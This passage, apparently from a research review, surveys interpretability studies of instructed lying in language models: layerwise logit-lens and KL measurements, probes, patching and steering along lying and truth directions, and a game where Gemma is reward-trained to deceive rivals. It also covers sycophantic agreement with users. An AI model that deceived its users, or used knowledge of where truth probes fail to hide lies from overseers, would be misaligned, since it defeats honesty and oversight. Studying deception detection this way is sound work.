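A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they are the same. At layer 25, the alignment was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the base model. The paper reports this as a ratio of 8.4, calculated from unrounded values. The ratio is large partly because the base value is close to zero. Two random directions in a space of this size (2,560 dimensions) typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Comparing each model's highest alignment at any layer gives a ratio of about 6. Even in the tuned model, the judgment direction accounts for only about a tenth of the framing direction's squared length (0.31² is about 0.1).

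The alignment is closely related to the logit lens. Apart from the final normalisation, f_l · j is how much the framing changes the lens's logit difference between "Yes" and "No". A high value shows that the framing has become readable as an answer, but not that the model uses it.

Interventions on the tuned model give good causal evidence that it uses the framing. At layer 20, patching the last position's vector from the condemning version into the sympathetic run reproduced 89 percent of the difference in judgment, and the reverse patch reproduced 52 percent. When Konrad and colleagues replaced the outputs of ten selected attention heads with their averages, the effect of the framing fell from 12.18 to 5.04. When they did the same to ten random heads, the effect was 12.41.

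The claim that the base model doesn't use it is less certain, because it depends on the model's answer not changing. When the two answers are the same, patching has no difference to reproduce. The base model may not produce a verdict at the last position. Testing whether its preference for "Yes" varies with the correct answer to simple factual questions would help check this.

The figure of 8.4 also comes from one pair of models. Framing affected the verdict in all ten tuned models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the alignment peaked at 0.25, not far below Gemma's, but the framing changed the verdict by only 3.60 logits. Alignment is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the effect.

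### Which components does tuning change?

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B comes to agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. This is closer to the experiments on lying, because in both cases something in the prompt leads the model away from the answer it would otherwise give, though here the model isn't told to lie. Most of the attention heads with the largest effects were already important in the base model. Tuning made the early ones stronger. The ten strongest heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

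Instruction tuning can weaken or strengthen responses the base model already has. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures how much each attention head responds to moral content in 14 models. Tuning hardly changed how the response was divided among the heads, but the total response fell by 48 percent in Llama 3.2 1B and by 14 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, and rose by 20 percent in Qwen2.5 14B. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* finds that base models already represent the moral signal that affects their judgments, and that supervised fine-tuning, rather than the later preference training, reshapes it.

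### Tuned models settle on a word later

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared how quickly base and tuned models approach their final predictions. At each layer, he measured the KL divergence between the lens readout and the same model's final output. In six pairs of models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version was further from its final prediction in the late layers than the base version was. After he matched the two versions for confidence in their final predictions, the tuned version was still further away, by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens.

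The chat template contributes to this delay. Zhou had tuned models write replies, then fed the same replies through the base models and through the tuned models with and without the template. The tuned models' late gap exceeded the base models' by 1.18 nats with the template and 0.55 without it, so the template accounted for about half of the difference. On text written by the base models, the template added 0.18 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero.

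Zhou also exchanged MLP blocks between the base and tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting the tuned model's blocks from layers 19 to 31 into the base model increased the gap by 0.31 nats, and the opposite exchange reduced it by 0.29. Exchanging early or middle blocks had smaller effects on average across five pairs. In a second set of runs, inserting late base blocks into tuned models still clearly reduced the delay, but inserting tuned blocks into base models no longer had an effect distinguishable from zero.

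In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the late blocks with those of the base model mainly affected style. On prompts that tested whether the model wrote like an assistant, the intact model won 94.7 percent of blind comparisons. On 60 multiple-choice questions, the replacement lowered accuracy from 52 to 48 percent, a difference of two questions.

The late layers can't account for everything that tuning adds. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports that replacing a base model's late layers with tuned ones changed its top word in about half of the cases where the two models' top words differed. But the tuned model's word ranked first much more often when the earlier layers were tuned as well.

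Experiments on grammar show a similar delay. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tests sentences where the model must work out who performs an action, such as "Ann promised Bob to leave". In two base models, patching helped most at or near the layer where a probe worked best. In two tuned models, it helped most about ten layers later. Only Qwen3 0.6B was tested in both base and tuned versions, so the difference could partly reflect the choice of models.

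If "Sydney" overtakes "Canberra" only near the end of a chat model's network, some of that delay may therefore be typical of tuned models.

### Template tokens before and after tuning

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared template tokens in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder, which breaks down both models' internal states into a shared set of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model and counts as chat-only if its direction in the base model has almost no length. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

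The researchers then tested how much these tokens affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's states at the middle layer, replaced only those at the template tokens with the chat model's states, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The replacement roughly halved the difference between the resulting predictions and the intact chat model's for the second to tenth tokens of the reply. They left out the first token because the model predicts it from a template token, where the state was already the chat model's.

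These results are good evidence that tuning gives the template tokens a substantial role. They also fit the conclusion of *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that chat models' decisions to refuse depend on the template region. But they don't show that the tokens hold an answer. The chat-only features concern things like whether to refuse, how long the reply should be, and whether the user has stated something false. A base model may also have had little training on the template's special markers, so some of the improvement could come from replacing poorly formed states. Minder and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish new features from old ones that have become active in different places.

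No published study appears to have looked for candidate answers at the template tokens in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. Running the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the chat prompt would leave the same doubt about unfamiliar markers. A fairer comparison would give both versions a plain-text prompt that includes the instruction to lie and ends in "Answer:", and would keep only the questions on which both lie. If false cities also ranked first in the base model at "Answer", the second-to-last token, neither the chat template nor instruction tuning would be necessary for the pattern that Huan and colleagues call rehearsal.

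## How soon honest and false answers part across the layers

If a model has to find the true answer before it can avoid it, a lie might take more layers to settle than an honest answer. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) appear to have been the first to measure this, in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*. They took the idea from the finding in psychology that people tend to respond more slowly when they lie. A model runs the same number of layers for every answer, so they looked at how its prediction changes from layer to layer rather than at response time. True answers settled in earlier layers, but much of the difference may come from how many false answers a question allows.

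### The first measurements

Their main model was zephyr-7b-beta, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. They gave it unfinished statements with an instruction to tell the truth or to lie, and kept only the statements it completed correctly when told to tell the truth and falsely when told to lie. They read the vector at the last token of the prompt, such as the "is" just before "Paris" or "Rome". Because the next token is the answer itself, these readings avoid the last-layer switch that complicates readings at template tokens.

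At every layer, they used the logit lens to track the entropy, the probability of the word the model eventually produced, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) between the readout and the final prediction. If p_L is the distribution after the last layer and p_l is the readout after layer l, then

KL(l) = sum over all tokens v of p_L(v) × log(p_L(v) / p_l(v))

Suppose the final prediction is 90 percent "Canberra" and 10 percent "Sydney". A layer that gives each city 50 percent has a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.53 bits. A later layer that gives them 80 and 20 percent has a divergence of about 0.05 bits. A curve that falls early therefore means the remaining layers hardly change the prediction.

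When the model told the truth, the probability of its answer rose in earlier layers and reached a higher level than when it lied. The entropy was lower in the middle and late layers. The KL divergence started out higher but fell earlier and faster. Results were qualitatively similar for two Llama chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with the tuned lens, and with other wordings of the instructions.

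The effect was larger for a set of statements about cities and much smaller for FreebaseStatements, where the model gave correct completions less often and was probably less certain of the truth. Dombrowski and Corlouer describe their analysis as exploratory, and it relies on descriptive statistics such as medians and quartiles.

### One truth, many falsehoods

The researchers attribute most of the effect to the fact that a question usually has many more false answers than true ones. If "Canberra" has a probability of 90 percent and one other word has the remaining 10 percent, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If a lying model gives eight false cities 12.5 percent each, the entropy is 3 bits. The higher entropy doesn't mean that lying took more computation, because the model may produce each false city as easily as Canberra. The spread of probability across answers would also explain the weak result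 on FreebaseStatements, since honest predictions are spread out too when the model is uncertain of the truth.

Having several options can even make a lie look slower. In an invented example, 1,000 irrelevant words have a logit of zero, and each layer adds one point to the logit of every acceptable answer. The only difference between the two conditions is the number of acceptable answers:

| | One true answer | Eight equally good false answers |
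|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the start | 10.0 bits | 7.0 bits |
| Logit at which an acceptable answer reaches 10 percent | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Logit at which the KL divergence falls to 1 bit | 6.9 | 4.8 |

(The final prediction in this example divides all the probability evenly among the acceptable answers.)

Each false city needs about one and a half more layers to reach 10 percent, only because it shares the probability with seven others. The example also reproduces the higher starting divergence for true answers. But in the last row the divergence falls to a low level sooner for lies, which contradicts the measurements. So the number of false answers alone, at least in this simple form, doesn't explain the whole result. The late layers may still be narrowing down the false answers, or the true answer may first become the most probable and then lose probability.

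### Questions with only two answers

True/False questions remove the difference in how many honest and false answers are possible, because each statement has one of each. In a balanced set, "True" is the lie as often as "False" is. The entropy over the two words can't exceed 1 bit, whether the model is told to answer honestly or to lie. Dombrowski and Corlouer recommended testing questions of this kind, but no later study appears to have repeated all three of their measurements on instructed lies with two possible answers.

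A model choosing between only two answers can lie without high entropy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that when a Llama model with eight billion parameters was given five increasingly strong instructions to lie, its entropy over the two permitted answers fell at every step, from 0.490 with the weakest instruction to 0.283 with the strongest.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave True/False questions to Llama 2 70B Chat, which has 80 layers. Probes and activation patching independently identified five layers as crucial to the model's dishonest answers. This result doesn't show whether a lie settles later than an honest answer, because a layer can be crucial for lying without being the one where the answer settles.

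In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct to predict, from the last prompt position, the answer that the instruction called for. With the better of their two types of probe, accuracy in Llama first passed 75 percent at layer 13 under a truthful instruction and at layer 14 under a deceptive one. In Gemma, it did so at layers 19 and 20, respectively.

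The delay is at most one layer, but these probes can't show when the model forms the lie. On a True/False question, the lie is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects whether the statement is true can predict the lie just as well if its output is reversed. The probes may therefore have detected whether the statement was true in both conditions, before the model had turned that into an answer.

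The instruction to lie affects the network's internal states several layers before this. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed individual True/False runs through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that honest and lying runs diverged at around layer 9. They also examined failed lies, in which the model answered truthfully despite an instruction to lie. The failed lies stayed close to the successful lies along the direction that separates honest runs from lying ones, but close to the honest runs along the direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. The first direction therefore seems to reflect the instruction, and the second how the model responds to it.

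A classifier that used these two directions and a third, for true versus false statements, could tell the three kinds of run apart with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 77 percent on instructions it hadn't seen in training, so its accuracy didn't depend only on particular wordings.

The forum post *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms* describes a similar order in Llama 2 7B Chat. Honest and lying prompts formed separate clusters at layers 8 to 9, and true and false statements separated at layers 13 to 14 under both instructions. The model often began its lies with "*wink wink*" instead of "true" or "false", so a lens reading of the next word would have missed the answer in those cases.

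A false answer may become the model's preferred answer many layers after the runs diverge. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examines multiple-choice questions on which the user suggests a wrong option. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the logit lens shows the preference shifting towards the user's option around layer 19. The KL divergence between readouts with and without the user's opinion peaks around layer 23. The model is agreeing with a user rather than following an instruction to lie, but the options are the same four letters in both conditions.

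The two conditions may also look alike at one token and differ at a later one. In an exploratory test on two models, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to cases where a model must decide whether a customer is entitled to something. The lens readings for "yes" versus "no" were similar under honest and deceptive framing at the customer's question, then diverged at the first token of the decision.

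### A direction for lying

Huan and colleagues used a single direction at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to measure the difference between honest and lying runs. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for the truth and one for a lie. In one pair, the prompts ask the model to describe the capital of France, either factually or while intentionally stating that it is Berlin. They subtracted the internal state for the truthful prompt from the state for the lying one, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and took the first component as the lying direction. The further a token's vector points along this direction, the stronger the "lying signal".

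In a sample reply about artificial intelligence, the signal was weak in layers 0 to 10, varied widely in layers 10 to 15 and was steady after that. The researchers interpret these as stages in which the model processes the text, forms the lie and then refines it. They acknowledge that firmer claims about the layers would need many more prompts, perhaps thousands.

A steady signal in the late layers also doesn't show that those layers help produce the lie. Whatever layers 10 to 15 add remains in the residual stream, so the signal would persist even if later layers did nothing with it. The signal may also partly reflect the instruction to lie, since the failed lies that Yang and colleagues examined resembled lies along a similar direction even though the answers were true.

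To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Huan and colleagues added it to the model's internal states in layers 10 to 15:

h(l) ← h(l) + λ v(l)

Here v(l) is the direction at layer l, oriented towards honesty, and λ sets the strength of the steering. When the model was instructed to lie, the share of honest answers rose from 20 to 60 percent at λ = 1 and fell to zero at λ = -1. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 61.3 percent without steering and 59.7 percent at λ = 1, so the model became more honest without losing much of what it knew.

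This is good evidence that the direction can influence whether the model lies, but weaker evidence about when lies normally form. Steering might work by weakening the instruction before the model has chosen a false answer, and showing that layers 10 to 15 are special would require testing equally strong steering at other depths. Campbell and colleagues also made lying models answer honestly by patching 46 attention heads, or 0.9 percent of the total.

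Huan and colleagues then used PCA to plot the internal states for correct answers, honest mistakes and lies in two dimensions. Honest mistakes were generally closer to correct answers than lies were, and the groups became more distinct in deeper layers. One explanation is that a model making a mistake does much the same thing as when it answers correctly, but with worse information. The distance could also reflect the prompts, since correct answers and honest mistakes both came from instructions to be honest, while the lies came from instructions to give a falsehood. Failed lies, where the model is told to lie but doesn't give a false answer, would be a useful fourth group for comparison.

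Honest mistakes do differ from correct answers in other ways. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as unknown if at least eight were wrong. For unknown questions, true and false statements were harder to separate in the model's internal states than for known ones, and in later layers they formed curves instead of lying along a straight line. The researchers suggest that the model has no stable representation of the fact in these cases.

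### What the comparison with human effort supports

One explanation for why people take longer to lie is that they have to recall the truth and suppress it. In a single pass through a 32-layer network, an answer that settles at layer 25 takes no more computation than one that settles at layer 20, because all the layers run either way. Late settling can at most indicate that the alternatives stayed close for longer.

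Some evidence links how late a model settles on the correct answer to how difficult people find the question. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 base language models on tasks that included naming capitals. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. The layer from which the correct answer stayed ahead of the wrong one was generally later for these questions. Measures based on all the layers also improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times over those from the final output alone, although many individual measures had almost no relationship with the human data.

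These models had not been told to lie. Sydney competes with Canberra as Chicago does with Springfield, so even an honest answer about Australia's capital might settle late. False answers can also develop more slowly than true ones without any instruction to deceive. *CHAIR* (2025) traces candidate answers to three questions through Llama 3 8B Instruct. Near the end of the network, the scores of true answers rose by 6 to 8 points per layer, compared with 2 to 4 for false ones. Three questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but a study of lies should include ordinary wrong answers as a control.

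Written reasoning is a closer counterpart to response time, because a model that writes more uses more computation. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who answers without regard for the truth.

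| Model | Reduction in reasoning tokens, truth-teller compared with liar | Reduction, truth-teller compared with indifferent role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.0% | 75.3% |

(The Gemma figures cover only replies with written reasoning. Gemma skipped it in 28.4 percent of replies as a truth-teller and 5.8 percent as a liar.)

In two models, the indifferent role needed about as much reasoning as lying, and in the third it needed more. The researchers had expected it to need the least, since it doesn't require the model to work out the truth or suppress it. The extra reasoning may therefore come from interpreting an unusual role or from acting against training that favours honesty. Each question also had four options, so a lying model could choose among three wrong answers, and the models sometimes wrote out their deliberations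 about which to pick.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that reasoning tends to make models more honest, and that deceptive answers are easier to disrupt. In one test on Olmo 3 7B, internal states partway between those of two honest runs favoured the honest answer in all 294 cases, while states partway between those of two deceptive runs favoured the deceptive answer in only 146 of 294. This difference in stability doesn't mean that the deceptive answers took more effort to produce.

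## True answers that are represented first and reversed later

In the lying grid for the question about Australia, "Canberra" ranks first at the question mark, and the false cities appear only at later tokens. This order fits a two-stage account of instructed lies, in which the model first represents the truth and then transforms it to follow the instruction. Researchers have mostly tested the account on True/False questions, where a lie is simply the opposite of the truth. If +1 stands for a true statement or an instruction to be honest, and -1 for a false statement or an instruction to lie, the model has to calculate

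answer = truth × instruction

where +1 means "True" and -1 means "False". Neither factor predicts the answer on its own, so the model must combine them somewhere. A lie about Australia's capital takes one more step, because reversing the truth rules out Canberra but doesn't supply Sydney.

### A flip partway through Llama 2

Campbell, Ren and Guo found an early sign of such a reversal in *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023). They trained linear probes to detect whether a statement was true from each attention head's output at the last position, one set under an honest prompt and another under a lying prompt. They then tested each set under the other prompt. Before about layer 23 of the 80 layers in Llama 2 70B Chat, a fair number of probes still worked under the other prompt, with accuracies of up to about 90 percent. In later layers, many did far worse than chance, with accuracies as low as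 10 percent, and the weights of the honest and lying probes pointed in nearly opposite directions.

These probes would be right if their output were reversed, so the signal is still present. The researchers suggest that the model estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23. They add that the flip might instead reflect an intention to lie, or the word the model is about to produce.

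Their other measurements are some evidence against the last possibility. Attention layers before layer 40 added almost nothing directly to the scores for "True" and "False", and most of attention's direct contribution came from layers 45 to 75. The flip therefore happens long before attention adds the answer to the output scores, although the model could already represent the answer in some other form.

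*Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, the forum post that divides lying in Llama 2 7B Chat into stages, describes this change as a rotation. After true and false statements separate, the direction between them starts to turn in the lying condition, and by about layer 19 it is nearly opposite to the honest one. *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, a workshop paper, reports the same three stages in 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also finds that a model's progress through the third stage predicts whether it can lie. This finding is not very surprising, because a model that ignores the instruction to lie gives the same answers in both conditions, so its representations need not differ.

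### The factuality direction turns in Llama 3.1 8B

Yang and colleagues measured this reversal in more detail. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether statements were true or false, using simple facts and examples from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. In the honest condition, they used a fixed prompt to request normal, helpful answers. In the lying condition, they tried 156 wordings of the instruction to lie, such as "Lie on the following question." They repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B.

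For each layer and condition, they calculated the factuality direction:

d(l) = mean vector after layer l (true statements) - mean vector after layer l (false statements)

They then calculated the cosine c(l) between the honest and lying directions, which is -1 when the two are opposite. Just after true and false statements separate, the directions are almost parallel. From about layer 9, the lying direction turns away from the honest one, and in the paper's main illustration it ends up nearly opposite.

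To reduce each curve to one number, they took the largest fall in cosine between the two halves of the network:

rotation = maximum of c(i) - c(j), for any layer i in the first half and any layer j in the second half

If the cosine is 0.9 at layer 8 and falls to -0.8 at layer 28, the rotation is 0.9 - (-0.8) = 1.7, out of a maximum of 2.

The rotation averaged 1.45 over the lying prompts. If the cosine starts close to 1, it falls to about -0.45, an angle of 117 degrees, so a typical instruction to lie turns the direction past perpendicular but well short of opposite. A dip at a single layer can also produce the same score as a lasting reversal. In the six prompts grouped as failures, where the model didn't lie as instructed, the rotation still averaged 1.03.

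The evidence for the first stage is that a linear classifier separated true from false statements with high accuracy in both conditions before the turn. Whether the classifier detected truth is less clear. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. For example, "Beijing is a city in Serbia" is both false and improbable as text. Either property would separate the two groups, and a model could use either one to select its output.

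### Viewpoints, flattery and honest mistakes

The reversal would be a useful sign of deception if it occurred only when the model lied, so Yang and colleagues looked for it in three other tasks. In the first, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. For this task, they used the direction between "left" and "right" instead of the factuality direction. In the second, the prompt tells the model to agree with a user who states a wrong opinion. The third compares questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong, both under an honest prompt.

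| Task | Prompts | Average rotation | Lowest cosine, if it starts at 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | -0.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Another person's viewpoint | 20 | 1.40 | -0.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with the user | 97 | 1.16 | -0.16 | 0.632 |
| Honest mistakes | 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

The viewpoint result is the most important because the model rotates the direction almost as far as it does when lying, even though its answer is true. As in an instructed lie, the model takes a known value, Alice's left, and reverses it, here because the question asks about Bob. Rotation is therefore not specific to deception. It is also less likely that template tokens serve only lying, since a truthful task seems to need a similar transformation.

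The other two results are less clear than the paper's main text implies. The text reports rotation for agreement with the user and none for honest mistakes, but the statistical test supports the opposite conclusion in both cases. For that test, the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rotation. The p-value for agreement with the user was 0.632, which means that most shuffles produced at least as much rotation as the real labels.

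This result may reflect a flaw in the test. One shuffled group can contain slightly more true statements than the other by chance, so the shuffled direction could turn for the same reason as the real one. If so, a high p-value wouldn't mean that the real direction doesn't turn. For honest mistakes, the cosine is hard to interpret because the groups form curves in the later layers and the comparison is between different questions rather than between two instructions for the same questions.

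Some of the rotation under a lying prompt might come from the change of prompt rather than from the reversal. Comparing two honest prompts with different wording would help test this, but that control is missing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without additional context in four chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which discusses that study, context can rotate and stretch the direction without destroying it.

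Another useful control would be a swapped code, in which the model honestly applies a rule that "True" means false. Campbell, Ren and Guo included a prompt of this kind among their lying prompts. With the same question and the same opening of the reply, Llama 2 70B still gave the factually correct word for 87 percent of the science statements under the swapped rule, but for only 3 percent when told to answer "in a lying manner". At least in this older model, the two requests had different effects, even though they call for the same words. Comparing rotation under the two instructions in a model that follows both would show whether lying involves anything beyond the swap.

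### The truth can survive the turn

The word "reversed" suggests that the network replaces the truth with its opposite. However, the factuality direction can turn around even if the truth stays exactly where it was. Suppose that the vector contains one component t for whether the statement is true, and another component a, at right angles to it, for the answer the model will give. When the model is honest, true statements lead to the answer "True", so the two components change together. When it lies, they change in opposite ways:

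honest direction = t + a

lying direction = t - a

cosine = (|t|² - |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²)

Before the model has worked out an answer, a is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is 0.9 when a is 0.23 times as long as t, 0 when they are equally long, and -0.8 when a is three times as long. The fall from 0.9 to -0.8 matches the rotation of 1.7 in the earlier example, although t hasn't changed. In this picture, the network adds an answer component to the truth component, and the answer component eventually becomes the larger of the two.

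A game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* comes close to testing this. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the bit and rivals the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. The study trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested.

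In ally trials, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish them. It learns a direction like t + a, where t represents the truth and a represents the answer. When the probe is trained on both kinds of trial with the bit as the label, the answer component points the wrong way half of the time, so the probe has to rely on t.

The study scored both probes on rival trials by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0. Guessing gives 0.5. At the last layer, probes trained on allies alone scored 0.006, meaning they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, while probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The scores were similar, 0.015 and 1.000, for Gemma 2 9B without the reward training, when a prompt told it to deceive rivals. Probes could therefore still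 read the truth from the last layer at the position where the model was about to lie.

The main weakness is that the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 in an instructed Gemma model and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying unlikely, although no model lied reliably in that version.

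The study also found that the best direction for reading the truth differed from the best one for changing the answer. Adding different amounts of each direction to the vector at layer 32 of the instructed model changed how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 37 to 52 percent with the direction learned from both kinds of trial, and from 16 to 93 percent with the one learned from allies alone. This would be expected if late layers act mainly on the answer component and the truth component remains as a record with less influence.

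These findings affect how to interpret the rotation in Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues fit a new direction in each condition. In the lying condition, the truth and the answer are always opposite, so the fitted direction mixes them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how much this can matter in the same model. On rival trials with one wording of the instruction to deceive, a probe refitted on that wording scored 0.080, while a probe fitted on another wording scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally trials.

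### At which token does the reversal happen?

Yang and colleagues read the vectors at "a single token position" but don't say which one. If they used the last prompt position, part of the turn is unavoidable. After the last layer, an honest model must score "True" higher for true statements than for false ones, and a lying model must do the reverse. The two factuality directions must therefore point opposite ways along W_U[True] - W_U[False], the direction that decides between the words. A successful lie doesn't require this at the end of the statement or at a template token, so a turn there would be more surprising. Even at the last position, the need to output the opposite word wouldn't explain why the turn begins as early as layer 9.

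Whether a template token reflects the truth or the coming lie seems to depend on the model family. After reward training on a version of the game in which the model answers with the digit itself, a truth probe in Llama 3.1 8B was backwards at the last prompt position but still correct at the third-last token, which is the word "assistant" in Llama's template. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B showed a similar but weaker pattern, with an AUROC between 0.687 and 0.987 at the third-last token. In Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC at that token was at most 0.197, so the probe was already backwards there.

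In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo copied the outputs of 46 attention heads from an honest run into a lying run, and varied how many tokens at the end of the prompt they patched. The table gives the share of correct answers for the set of scientific facts.

| Tokens patched | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 4.4% |
| last 1 | 8.8% |
| last 5 | 35.2% |
| last 10 | 35.2% |
| last 15 | 70.4% |
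| last 25 | 83.0% |

Patching the last token alone hardly helped, so these heads don't make the model lie only by acting where it produces the answer. The largest gain came from the tokens between the tenth and the fifteenth from the end. The prompts ended with the start of a reply, "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", which is about 12 tokens long. By that rough count, the tokens with the largest gain cover the beginning of this reply and part of the marker that closes the user's message.

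This result fits the finding by Huan and colleagues that lies depend on tokens between the question and the answer, but it doesn't isolate the template, because the researchers always patched every token from a given point to the end. Patching only the closing marker would isolate it.

### What the attention heads pass on

Yang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, to make an honest run behave like a lying one. For 20 lying prompts, with up to 100 statements each, they replaced the outputs of attention heads in the honest run with the same heads' average outputs from the lying run. Most heads had little effect on their own. The heads with the strongest effects were in layers 13 to 15, where Huan and colleagues also found heads that matter for lying in this model.

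Patching a few of the top-ranked heads together produced most of the shift in the "True" and "False" scores. It also made the factuality direction turn in the honest run, as it does in the lying run. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

The paper's introduction presents this as evidence of a causal link between rotation and behaviour, but according to the section on the experiment, the results "do not directly establish a causal effect of rotation on behavior". The heads may cause both the rotation and the behaviour, or the rotation may be how the network represents a changed answer. To test the rotation, an experimenter could leave the heads unchanged and reflect each vector along the factuality direction at a middle layer. If the rotation causes the lie, this should make honest answers false.

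The patching more strongly supports a different part of the two-stage account. An average over many statements can't indicate whether the current one is true. If the researchers averaged over both true and false statements, which the paper doesn't specify, the patched heads could supply only the instruction. The model would still have to get the truth from the current run and combine it with the instruction, as in the formula at the start of this section. The Llama 2 patches are weaker evidence for this because they used outputs from an honest run, which might have carried a finished answer.

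### Is the readable truth what the model uses?

Long and colleagues propose that the reversal happens late. They gave seven chat models factual statements with truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. The deceptive prompt called the model "a dishonest AI assistant" and asked it to assess the statement incorrectly. The paper reports that all the models readily followed this instruction, but its own results for simple affirmative statements show otherwise:

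| Model | Correct when told to be truthful | Correct when told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Only Llama and Gemma usually lied when told to be deceptive, and the researchers went on to probe these two models. Both lied much less consistently on negated statements, such as that a city is not in a given country. Llama still judged 32 percent of those correctly, and Gemma 44 percent.

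Long and colleagues' probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal survives an instruction to lie, and that later layers then raise the score of the opposite word. They reason that a single dividing plane predicts the answer under every prompt. However, they describe training a separate probe for each prompt, and separate probes would succeed whether or not the representation had already flipped. Training a probe in one condition and testing it in another, as in the Llama 2 study, is a better test. They acknowledge that their probes can't prove the late change and that they ran no causal interventions.

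In Llama, the average internal features under truthful and deceptive prompts differed most around layers 10 to 16, while those under truthful and neutral prompts stayed close throughout. Each average combines true and false statements, so the differences between them mainly reflect the instruction. They are good evidence that the instruction has a strong effect at this depth, but not that the model reverses its representation of the truth there.

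Tiwari and colleagues ran the missing intervention in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, next to the layer where those probes peak. Under the deceptive prompt, the truth direction still separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it from the vector changed 18.1 percent of the answers. When the researchers instead removed 16 features, chosen by how much each contributed to the probe's output given how strongly it was active, 17.6 percent of the answers changed. When they chose 16 features only by how closely these pointed along the probe's direction, about 6 percent changed. The truth direction therefore has some influence on what the model says, but most answers stay the same without it.

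Gemma still answered correctly 40 percent of the time under this prompt. In the run on 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times before any intervention. If half of the statements were true, it must have lied about nearly all of the false ones and told the truth about roughly 79 percent of the true ones.

Removing the shared features mostly switched answers from "True" to "False", but only 90 answers were "False" to begin with, so few could switch the other way. The removal changed 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones. Repeating the experiment only on statements that the model answers correctly when honest and incorrectly when lying would show whether a successful lie depends on the truth direction.

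### Lies in pursuit of a goal

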